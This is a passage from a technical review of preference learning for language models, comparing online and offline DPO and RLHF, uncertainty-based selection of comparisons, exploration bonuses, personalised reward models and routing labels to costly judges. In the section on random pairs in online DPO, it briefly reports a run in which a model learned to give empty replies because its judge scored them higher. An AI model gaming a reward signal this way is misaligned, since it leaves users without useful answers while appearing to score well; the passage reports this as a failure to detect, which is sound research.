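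Other results also fit the explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones. Nearly tripling the amount of online training data by adding new prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. But all this evidence comes from summarisation, and the researchers present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

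The newest study, Zhang, Zhou and Cai's *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), goes further and drops the new outputs. They first confirmed that several rounds of DPO on new outputs beat offline DPO when both started with the same comparisons. They also found that a separate preference model was more accurate on generated responses than the preferences implied by a DPO policy.

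DP3O fits a preference model and uses it to soften the labels on the original pairs. If a person preferred response A but the preference model gives A only a 60% chance of winning, DP3O uses a target between 60% and 100%, instead of treating A's win as certain as ordinary DPO does. The policy generates no responses during training, yet the results were comparable to those of repeated DPO rounds and took about 42% less training time.

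Part of the advantage of "online" training therefore comes from having a separate reward model, but this doesn't fully explain the results of Tang and colleagues. Their shuffled pairs also carried the preference model's labels, yet on most tasks a policy trained on them did worse than one that received the pairs in their original order. The timing of the pairs seems to have mattered. It mattered less with larger policies, for which training on shuffled pairs came much closer to online training on two of three tasks.

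### What new labels add

None of these experiments on the policy's new outputs collected more labels from the original judge. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) did so with iterative DPO, which alternates between labelling the policy's outputs and training on all the comparisons collected so far. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a practical guide to this approach, attributes its benefit to exploring more of the possible responses and reducing distribution shift.

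Xiong and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and gave each method the same budget of 77,000 labels. Offline DPO received all of its labels before training, while iterative DPO received 25,000 before training and the other 52,000 over three rounds. Each of those later labels compared a response from the current policy with one from the starting model.

They also tested multi-step rejection sampling, which uses new outputs but collects no new labels. It fits its own reward model to the 77,000 offline comparisons, then uses that model to select and label the policy's new responses in several stages.

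| Method | Labels from the original judge | New outputs | Reward from the original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 before training | No | 2.15 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 77,000 before training | Yes | 2.59 |
| Iterative DPO | 25,000 before and 52,000 during | Yes | 2.67 |

Iterative DPO clearly beat offline DPO, even though the researchers had used the original judge to pick the best offline version. But multi-step rejection sampling achieved about 85% of that gain without new labels. New labels seemed to matter more when GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts. Iterative DPO won 42 times against offline DPO and lost 13, whereas multi-step rejection sampling won 37 and lost 24.

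Responses from iterative DPO grew 63% longer between the first and third rounds, which may account for some of its improvement. In the end, though, they were only 9% longer than responses from offline DPO.

Xiong and colleagues still preferred new labels when a team can get them, because a fitted reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. The collapses Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models support this preference. When the policy drifts only modestly, a good reward model may already provide most of the benefit of new labels.

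### When older data did about as well

New outputs help less when the old ones already resemble what the policy generates. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, the starting model generated all the pairs in the offline dataset, and GPT-4o labelled them. An online round starting from the same model then did no better than offline DPO, as expected, because the reward model was only labelling the same kind of output that GPT-4o had already labelled. A further round starting from the offline DPO policy did improve performance.

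The benefit of online training also depends on the task. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, online training had a 71% win rate on summaries but made almost no difference on style tasks. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, found a similar contrast with a small language model. On helpfulness, offline IPO scored 0.925 and RLHF 0.932, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. On summaries, RLHF scored 2.78 and offline IPO 2.44. Tang and colleagues also found that, on Chatbot Arena data, offline imitation of the preferred responses did as well as the online version.

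Teams can also regenerate only some of their responses. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that generating new responses took 72% of the time in online DPO. In each round, their method regenerated only the lowest-reward responses and reused the rest. Regenerating 70% worked about as well as regenerating all of them with ordinary DPO, and 50% was enough with a version that gives more weight to pairs with a large reward gap. Regenerating a random half made the results significantly worse.

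Chen and colleagues chose low-reward prompts because these had the most room for improvement. In one round, the lower-scoring half of the prompts accounted for 69% of the increase in reward. Some of this increase probably didn't come from learning, since a second attempt after an unusually poor response is likely to be better anyway.

### Responses the policy never writes

New feedback corrects overestimates much more readily than underestimates. Suppose the rare third kind of response in the earlier example is excellent, with a true reward of 3, but the reward model scores it at −1. Training then reduces its share of the policy's outputs from 1% to 0.05%. Only about one in 1,000 comparisons in the next round will pair it with a different kind, so the error will probably remain. If the policy never produces such a response, comparisons between its outputs cannot correct the score.

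*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that offline methods are limited to behaviour that the starting model and the existing data already support well. Online feedback can overcome this limit, but a policy may take a very long time to write something new by chance.

An exploration bonus makes unfamiliar responses more likely. In its simplest form, the learner trains the policy on

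estimated reward + bonus for uncertainty

In the example, a bonus of 3 would raise the neglected response's score from −1 to 2 and its share of responses to 16%. About 54 of the next 200 comparisons would then compare it with another kind. Once those labels had corrected its score, the policy could use it for 59% of responses. But a bonus also encourages unfamiliar responses that turn out to be bad, so some labels must be used to identify them.

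Uncertainty is difficult to calculate directly for a large neural network. XPO, the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, instead adds a bonus term to the DPO loss that discourages responses like those already sampled, leaving more probability for others. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, XPO finds a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons, even if the starting model rarely writes good responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO needed less data than versions of DPO without the bonus. Such a bonus can require little extra computation. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), which uses another kind of bonus, training took around 12 hours with or without it.

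*Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (NeurIPS 2025) explains that the guarantees for XPO and all other earlier online methods, with or without deliberate exploration, require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, R. The cause is the quantity 1 / (p(1 − p)), which also weakened APO's guarantee and reaches about 22,000 when two rewards differ by 10. Large reward gaps are common for questions with objectively correct answers.

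The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, is the first proven to need a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of R. In experiments on two main uses of RLHF and several public benchmarks, SE-POPO learned from fewer samples than methods with and without exploration bonuses. The proof bounds worst-case growth in the number of comparisons, so it doesn't show how many a production team would save.

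Based on their theory, Xiong and colleagues recommend comparing the main policy with a second one that differs from it in informative ways without drifting too far. They interpret Anthropic's use of several checkpoints and Meta's use of different temperatures to vary responses as rough versions of this idea.

### Queries that follow the policy

Collecting feedback on current outputs is adaptive because the queries change with the policy, although nobody estimates how useful an answer would be. It saves effort in much the same way as the decision analysts' interviews. An analyst ignored option C because no answer about it could change the recommendation. Similarly, a policy stops producing most responses that score poorly, so people label few of them. But the analyst first checked that C could not be the best option, whereas a policy may stop producing a good response because its score was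 wrong.

The policy also keeps producing queries after the answers have stopped being useful. After the second round in the example, 75% of responses are thorough and 25% are short. Of the next 200 random pairs, about 126 would contain two responses of the same kind. About 74 would compare a short response with a thorough one, and earlier labels had already shown that the thorough one is better. Real responses of the same kind still differ in smaller ways, so labels on those pairs might teach the reward model something. A team that samples at random from its current policy has no estimate of how much, so it can't tell from the queries themselves when to stop.

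## Does selection by uncertainty beat random choice for language models?

A team that collects comparisons on its current policy's outputs can still choose which of those outputs to label. Researchers have tested using uncertainty to choose them since 2022, and their results range from no benefit to a tenfold reduction in the labels needed. The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines and partly because their selection rules measured very different things.

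### Ensembles that start from one model

Christiano and colleagues trained their ensembles from scratch, but a reward model for text normally starts from a pretrained language model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members is still useful for choosing queries when they all start from the same pretrained model.

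They used a version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 417 million parameters. Each member of the ensemble had a new output layer with random weights and trained on a different random half of the labels. The data were comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels.

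Over five runs, none of the three selection rules tested did significantly better than random choice. The rules were predictive entropy, ensemble disagreement and Thompson sampling, in which the program picks one member of the ensemble at random and acts as if its predictions were correct.

Any difference between selecting by uncertainty and selecting at random was likely to be small in this experiment, because even a model trained on the whole dataset agreed with people only 62% of the time, give or take three points, when guessing would have given 50%.

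To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on data labeled by this model, which let them measure each ensemble's error on every pair. Ideally, an ensemble's members would disagree most on the pairs where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members. With 42 members it was 0.36, the best result in any test, which means disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

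They suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from one pretrained model. A reward model needs fewer labels if it stays close to a good starting point, but an ensemble is only informative if its members differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models, or finding a way to imitate an ensemble of thousands with less compute. They doubted that the selection formula was the whole problem, because Christiano and colleagues had used a similar one successfully, though those results were mixed. The pool may also have limited the results, since newly written pairs might have been more informative than any it contained.

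### Finding the best of a hundred responses

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to generate 100 new responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for labelling. They left the language model unchanged and trained only small networks that mapped its internal representation of a response to a reward.

They used ten of these networks, each with its own random starting weights, and penalised each one for moving away from those weights. The penalty keeps the networks different where the labels give little guidance. Together the networks form a simple epistemic neural network, a model that takes an extra input called an epistemic index, which here selects one of the ten networks. If the predicted reward changes a lot with the index, the model is uncertain about that response.

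They compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- **Passive exploration** takes two random responses.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most, like the rule Christiano and colleagues used.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks a network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws again until it has a different response to compare with the first.

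A small example shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling differ. Suppose there are two networks and four responses.

| Response | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

Infomax compares C with D because one network gives C an 88% chance of winning and the other gives it 12%. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B because one network rates A highest and the other rates B highest. The networks' predictions for this pair are much closer, at 62% and 38%, but only this comparison could change which response the system gives. Labeling C and D might still help the reward model with other prompts.

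In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, the best method overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept choosing informative queries whether or not the information helped to identify good responses. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's human comparisons. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and when given the same pair twice, it made the same choice only about 62% of the time. With labels this noisy, p(1 − p) averages about 0.19, so choosing only exact ties would make each label worth about 1.3 random ones. Most of the tenfold saving must therefore have come from choosing more useful differences between responses.

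Part of the gain probably came from labelling the kind of responses that the reward model had to rank in the test. The finished system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so it depended on accurate scores for the best few. Passive exploration mostly labelled ordinary responses. Boltzmann exploration is a partial check on this explanation, because it also concentrates on high-scoring responses but doesn't use uncertainty estimates. It was the best of the methods without such estimates, but double Thompson sampling still did much better.

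Because the language model stayed fixed, the study measured how well a reward model could choose among the language model's responses. It did not test whether the same labels would train a better policy.

### Opposite rules for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to turn into an ensemble, but its log-ratio score gives every response an implied reward. Two studies in 2024 selected pairs by the gap between these rewards, one preferring large gaps and the other small ones.

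Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose the pairs with the largest gaps, on which the model was most confident. They wanted to find its confident mistakes, because these produce the largest corrections. They also tried choosing prompts by entropy, which is high when the model could answer in many different ways. A third method combined the two, filtering prompts by entropy and then picking the pairs with the largest gaps.

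The researchers trained two models with about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and the other to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the model wrote new pairs of responses, GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs that the rule ranked highest, and the researchers retrained from the starting model on all the labels so far. The win rates below are averages over nine runs. Reviews were compared with the starting model's, and summaries with human-written ones.

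| Task and labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing the largest gaps raised the average win rate by 1 to 6 points. On reviews, the rule reached 87% with 512 labels, about a third fewer than the 768 with which random choice reached 88%. The rule made no clear difference for the first 128 labels, as expected, because every response has an implied reward of zero before training.

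The selected batches contained many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. Such pairs become scarcer as the model learns, which may be why the advantage on reviews shrank from six points to two. None of the runs used more than 768 labels, so they don't show what would happen with tens of thousands.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) requested labels for pairs with small gaps. Their method, ADPO, went through an existing dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and used the recorded label only if the gap was below a threshold of 1.5. At that gap, the model gives the better-scoring response an 82% chance of being preferred. For pairs with larger gaps, ADPO trained the model on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

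With a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO scored slightly higher on average than ordinary DPO across six benchmarks, using 32,000 labels, about half as many as DPO used. Ji and colleagues' other results suggest that the choice of queries was not the reason for this advantage.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
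| Ordinary DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Small-gap pairs only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| Small-gap pairs plus pseudo-labels (ADPO) | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ordinary DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so stopping there would have saved nearly half the labels. Without pseudo-labels, training on the selected pairs did slightly worse than ordinary DPO despite using more labels. ADPO's improvement therefore came from pseudo-labels, and most of it was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. ADPO did worse than ordinary DPO on school mathematics and on a broad knowledge test.

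Neither rule measures epistemic uncertainty, since two equally good responses can produce a small gap and overconfidence can produce a large one.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026), which shares several authors with the Gemini Nano study, reports results with a language model that did change during training. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, programming, mathematics and other tasks. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, simulated the judge.

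They compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF** labels only the starting model's responses.
- **Periodic RLHF** replaces the policy that writes the responses after every 400 batches of 64 labels.
- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every batch, and labels two random responses out of 16.
- **Information-directed exploration** does the same, except that it labels the pair with the most uncertain outcome among the 16 responses.

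Earlier online RLHF methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the policy's training signal for every response. Without the nudge, the signal is the reward model's estimate of the response's chance of winning, minus one half. If response A has a 70% chance of beating B, A's signal is +0.2 and B's is −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate also avoided it, but gave worse results.

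To measure uncertainty, they added 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. One network in each pair keeps its random starting weights, while the other learns from the labels. Adding each pair's outputs to the reward model's main estimate gives 100 predictions. The trained networks can correct for the random ones where there are labels, but elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the predictions differ. This provides the variety that was missing from Gleave and Irving's ensembles and increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

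For each prompt, the program compares all 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses and labels the pair with the highest variance across the 100 predictions. One prompt asked for a judgment, without reasons, of whether a comment about getting water from food was positive or negative. The program's top choice was the pair "positive" and "Neutral." The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would have been nearly useless.

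Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. But the new method both trains online and selects by uncertainty, so this comparison does not separate the two effects. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, though *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article about the results, notes that it still fell short of information-directed exploration. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection by uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they report the tenfold reduction in labels only for the two combined.

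Offline RLHF is also an easier baseline to beat than the regularly updated policies that Anthropic and Meta used. Periodic RLHF is closer to their practice, but it produced its first new policy only after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it was still collecting comparisons of the starting model's responses.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. They fitted this curve to the results of each method:

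win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a larger b, the remaining losses shrink faster as labels are added. If the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels, it can reach a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline RLHF. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested.

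The formula assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%. In the Gemini Nano study, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. A larger reward model and a policy that keeps changing might delay this leveling off, but the existing results can't show for how long.

The simulator may also have made selection look more useful than it would be with people. It applies one standard to every response, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and don't vary with fatigue. The same simulator also scored the finished policies, so the experiment rewarded learning its preferences. Human judges might find the two responses in a selected pair hard to tell apart, as they did with Hejna and Sadigh's robot clips.

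### Random pairs in online DPO

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones, drawing both from the current policy. They used online DPO to train four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. Their training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, and they ran each combination three times.

Oh and colleagues used the combined rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest reward gaps. They call this selection by uncertainty, but the second step favours the pairs on which the policy is most confident. They didn't test an ensemble.

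Selection by uncertainty did not consistently improve the win rate against the starting model. With judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, randomly chosen pairs did better in every combination tested.

| Task and judge | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 86% | 79% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% |
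| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 52% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 49% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on selected pairs produced responses that the judges rated about as highly as the starting model's. Training on selected pairs gave higher average win rates on general instructions when Skywork's reward model was the judge, but those results varied a lot between runs.

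Some runs collapsed. In one, Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety-focused reward model as its judge, and its average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing. Its win rate still rose above 70%, because the judge scored empty replies higher. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks.

In that setting, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, while selected pairs left it unchanged. But the three random runs varied so much that a single collapse could account for the whole drop. On other tasks, selection didn't reliably prevent collapses. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, two of the three models lost more than nine points of average accuracy under both methods. With another judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points with selected pairs and gained slightly with random ones.

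Time per cycle rises from 9 seconds to 181, which could outweigh any saving on AI labels. But for human labels, the extra three minutes on one graphics processor would add little to the cost of a batch of 64, which is $83 by Banerjee and colleagues' estimate.

### How both results can be right

The two 2026 studies appear to contradict each other, but they tested different methods against different baselines.

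| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the main result | Offline RLHF | Online DPO with random pairs |
| Pairs selected | Those with the most disagreement among 100 predictions | Those with the largest reward gap in the policy's own estimate |
| Prompts | All of them | Those with the highest entropy |
| How labels train the policy | Through a separate reward model | Directly |
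| Labels | Under 20,000, against 200,000 offline | About 10,000 for each method |
| Size of policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |

The baseline accounts for some of the difference. Oh and colleagues gave both of their methods fresh outputs from the current policy, so their comparison leaves out the benefit of on-policy data, which the tenfold saving includes. The matching comparison in the Gemma study is between online RLHF with random pairs and information-directed exploration. Information-directed exploration did better, but the researchers don't state the improvement as a saving in labels.

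The selection rules may matter even more. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives response A a 95% chance of beating B. Their predictions have zero variance, so information-directed exploration would not select the pair, but a rule that favors large gaps would rank it highly. The poor results in online DPO are therefore evidence against selecting by large gaps, but not against selecting by ensemble disagreement.

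Filtering prompts by entropy could also do harm. Prompts with many possible answers have high entropy, so the filter may select too many open-ended requests and too few of the other kinds of prompts that researchers test the policy on. Random choice keeps the original mix of prompts, as does information-directed exploration, which selects only among responses to the same prompt.

With DPO, a label trains the policy only on the pair that the judge saw. In the Gemma study, labels trained a reward model, which then scored many other responses. For every 64 labels, the policy trained on 256 pairs, half of them responses to new prompts. A label that corrects the reward model can therefore affect the policy's behaviour on many prompts, so an informative label may be more useful than in DPO. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, which improved somewhat on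 offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method.

The number of labels is a weaker explanation. As labels increased, the advantage of double Thompson sampling grew, but the advantage Muldrew and colleagues found on film reviews shrank. Ten thousand labels should also have been enough to show a large benefit, since the Gemma study found its tenfold saving with fewer than 20,000.

The Gemma study's use of infomax is puzzling because the rule had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. One possible reason for the choice is that the policy now changed during training, unlike in the earlier work. Infomax wastes labels on responses already known to be poor, but a policy that improves after every batch produces fewer of them. The study doesn't report a comparison of the two rules in the new setting.

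### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which difference matters, a team could train one starting model on the same prompts with the same judge, using both online DPO and online RLHF with a separate reward model. For every prompt, the policy would write 16 responses, and the team would try five ways of choosing the pair to label:

- at random
- by the largest reward gap
- by the highest variance in an ensemble
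- by double Thompson sampling
- by the greatest difference between the language model's internal representations of the responses

The last rule needs no ensemble, so it would test whether selecting by variance works mainly because it avoids near-duplicates. The "positive" and "Neutral" example makes that explanation plausible. The program ranked those pairs before it had seen any labels, when the disagreement came only from the random networks and could reflect only differences between the responses.

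If selecting by variance beat random choice with both training methods, the large-gap rule would probably explain the poor results in online DPO. If it did so only with a separate reward model, the training method would be the more likely cause. If picking dissimilar responses worked as well as selecting by variance, teams could use fewer labels without estimating uncertainty.

The team would have to record performance at several label counts and use a second judge that had supplied no training labels. It would also need benchmarks to detect collapses, and enough runs to tell whether one method collapses less often. If selection by uncertainty uses extra computing time, random choice should have the same amount available, for instance to train the policy for longer.

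The team would also have to specify each rule exactly, because two studies could report results for the same named method while labelling opposite kinds of pairs. *CoAct* (2026), for example, uses the method of Muldrew and colleagues as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of what they did.

Testing ten combinations, with five runs each and 20,000 labels per run, would take a million labels. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues give, these would cost at most $20,000 with AI judges but $1.3 million with human judges. It would be cheaper to run the full experiment with an AI judge, then repeat only random choice and the best selection rule with human judges. Three runs of each would take 120,000 human labels and cost about $156,000.

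## Where is the value of a question still calculated?

Most teams that train reward models don't calculate which query to ask, but some developers working on related problems still do. Those problems are learning one user's preferences in a few questions, choosing which comparisons to send to an expensive judge, and ranking models by public vote.

### Interviewing one person

Decision analysts had to define the possible outcomes and write the questions before an interview began. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 do both, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 writes each question from a description of the task and the conversation so far. Depending on the version, the user judges an invented example, answers yes or no, or gives an open-ended reply. After five minutes, GPT-4 uses the transcript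 to predict how the user would judge new cases.

The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GATE predicted people's answers better than instructions they had written in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. People found GATE's interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Written instructions could also be wrong. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

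Li and colleagues define the goal as minimising

α × the user's time and effort + β × disagreement between the predictions and the user's choices

This sum includes the burden of answering, as the analysts' calculations did, but GPT-4 didn't calculate it for each question. Its prompt asked for a question that was informative and easy to answer, and the time limit ended the interview. In article recommendation, GATE also worked better than having people label existing articles. The choice of articles probably doesn't explain why labeling did worse, because exploratory tests with simulated users found no significant difference between choosing articles at random, choosing ones the model was uncertain about, and choosing a varied set. Asking whether someone enjoys reading about health can indicate their preferences about many articles at once.

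*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added an explicit calculation of each question's value. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The program then creates many possible sets of weights for these features, varying the weights most for the features ranked highest. Each question compares two options that each combine two features, which gives 990 possible questions. The program picks the question with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 words it and invents an article to illustrate each option. After the answer, the program favours the sets of weights that predicted it.

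About 40 people tested each version by answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between real news articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than pairs that GPT-4 had picked without the calculation. The wording also mattered, since predictions were significantly worse when people had to interpret the lists of features themselves. The study did not include random questions, so it does not show whether the calculation works better than choosing questions at random.

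In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) did test random questions. Their system, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone may want formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user five questions, chosen by information gain or by uncertainty, and predicts the preferences it hasn't asked about. The researchers scored the resulting responses on a scale from 0% (a response written without any information about the user) to 100% (one written with the full profile).

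| Method | Questions | Score across four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72–82% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 55–76% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87% |

Most of CAPE's advantage came from using correlations between preferences. Without them, it did little better than the average profile, however many questions users answered. Choosing questions adaptively saved only one question, with five working as well as six random ones. The users were simulated, and real users may give less consistent answers.

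### Personal reward models

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn the features from comparisons by many people, rather than choosing them by hand as the robotics researchers did. Their method, PReF, described in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, trains a neural network to give each response several basic scores. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, so PReF only has to learn the weights for each new user.

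PReF uses the same measure of uncertainty as APO, but it generates new pairs instead of choosing them from a fixed pool. It finds the combination of scores for which its estimate of the user's preferences is most uncertain, then has a language model generate two responses that differ in that combination. Ten to 20 answers from the user are enough to estimate the weights. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

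PReF asks a fixed number of questions, while *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lets the number depend on the answers. Its program learns a person's values from survey questions and uses those values to steer a language model's choices. For each question it hasn't asked, it estimates how much the answer would reveal about the person's answers to a target set of questions. This is more selective than reducing uncertainty about the person in general, since some facts about a person don't affect any prediction the program has to make.

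The program stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start. On questions from the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement from using all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42%. But the designers choose the fraction, and the rule does not weigh the improvement against the user's time.

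The method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) has a goal closer to that of the decision analysts. It generates a pool of responses to one prompt, has the user compare pairs until it meets a stopping condition, and returns one response from the pool. The possible actions are therefore known before the first question. The drawback, as Xu and colleagues point out, is that the user has to answer new questions for every prompt.

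### Sending only some comparisons to a costly judge

When a reward model can already predict a judge's answer, a team can use the prediction as the label. Ji and colleagues did this for pairs with large reward gaps, and Skywork's team accepted existing labels when its reward model agreed with them. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) decide prompt by prompt which labels to request during online training.

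For each prompt, the current policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 small reward models votes for the one it scores highest. The program measures how divided the votes are:

vote entropy = −Σ (share of votes) × log(share of votes)

If all 20 models choose the same response, the vote entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two responses, it is 0.69, using natural logarithms. In each batch of 128 prompts, the program finds the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones. Prompts with high scores go to the costly judge, and the reward models label the rest.

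The program also chooses different kinds of pairs for the two groups. For the costly judge, it takes the response that a randomly chosen reward model scores highest and pairs it with the response for which the models disagree most about the score difference between the two. When the reward models supply the label, it picks the pair on which their average prediction is most confident, excluding pairs that the individual models score as close to a tie. The policy trains on all the labels, but the reward models train only on those from the costly judge, not on their own predictions.

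Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, a 2024 method that also uses some labels from its own reward models but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% with 64,000 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
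| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% with 64,000 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 | 11.7% with 27,300 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

AERO used less than half as many costly labels as online DPO and scored higher with all three policies. Compared with SEA, its main benefit was needing fewer labels. To test whether routing by disagreement helped, the researchers compared it with sending the same share of prompts to the costly judge at random. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, routing by disagreement had a higher average win rate at every number of labels that both versions reached. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts helped, although the reward model that supplied the costly labels also judged these win rates and, unlike a person, always gave the same answer to the same comparison.

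Routing saves labels but takes more computing. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, AERO used about 110,000 fewer costly labels than online DPO and 93 more GPU-hours. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 for a human label, the saving would be about $143,000, far more than the extra computing would cost. At one cent for an AI label, it would be about $1,100, so routing would save money only if a GPU-hour cost less than about $12. AERO's threshold for sending a prompt to the judge doesn't take these prices into account.

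*CoAct* routes mathematics and science problems without an ensemble. The model answers each problem eight times, and the program treats the most common answer as better than the least common. It usually accepts this label if the answers are consistent enough, and sends the least consistent cases to the judge. Because a model can repeat the same mistake, the program also sends the judge some consistent cases, choosing those least like the problems on which the judge has already confirmed the model's preference. In the fourth round, 83% of the labels checked for this reason on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were wrong.

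The paper presents this as collaboration between people and AI, but the costly judge in the main experiments was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. It supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds. The ablations with Llama-3-8B show how much the choice of those labels mattered.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs labelled by the judge | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
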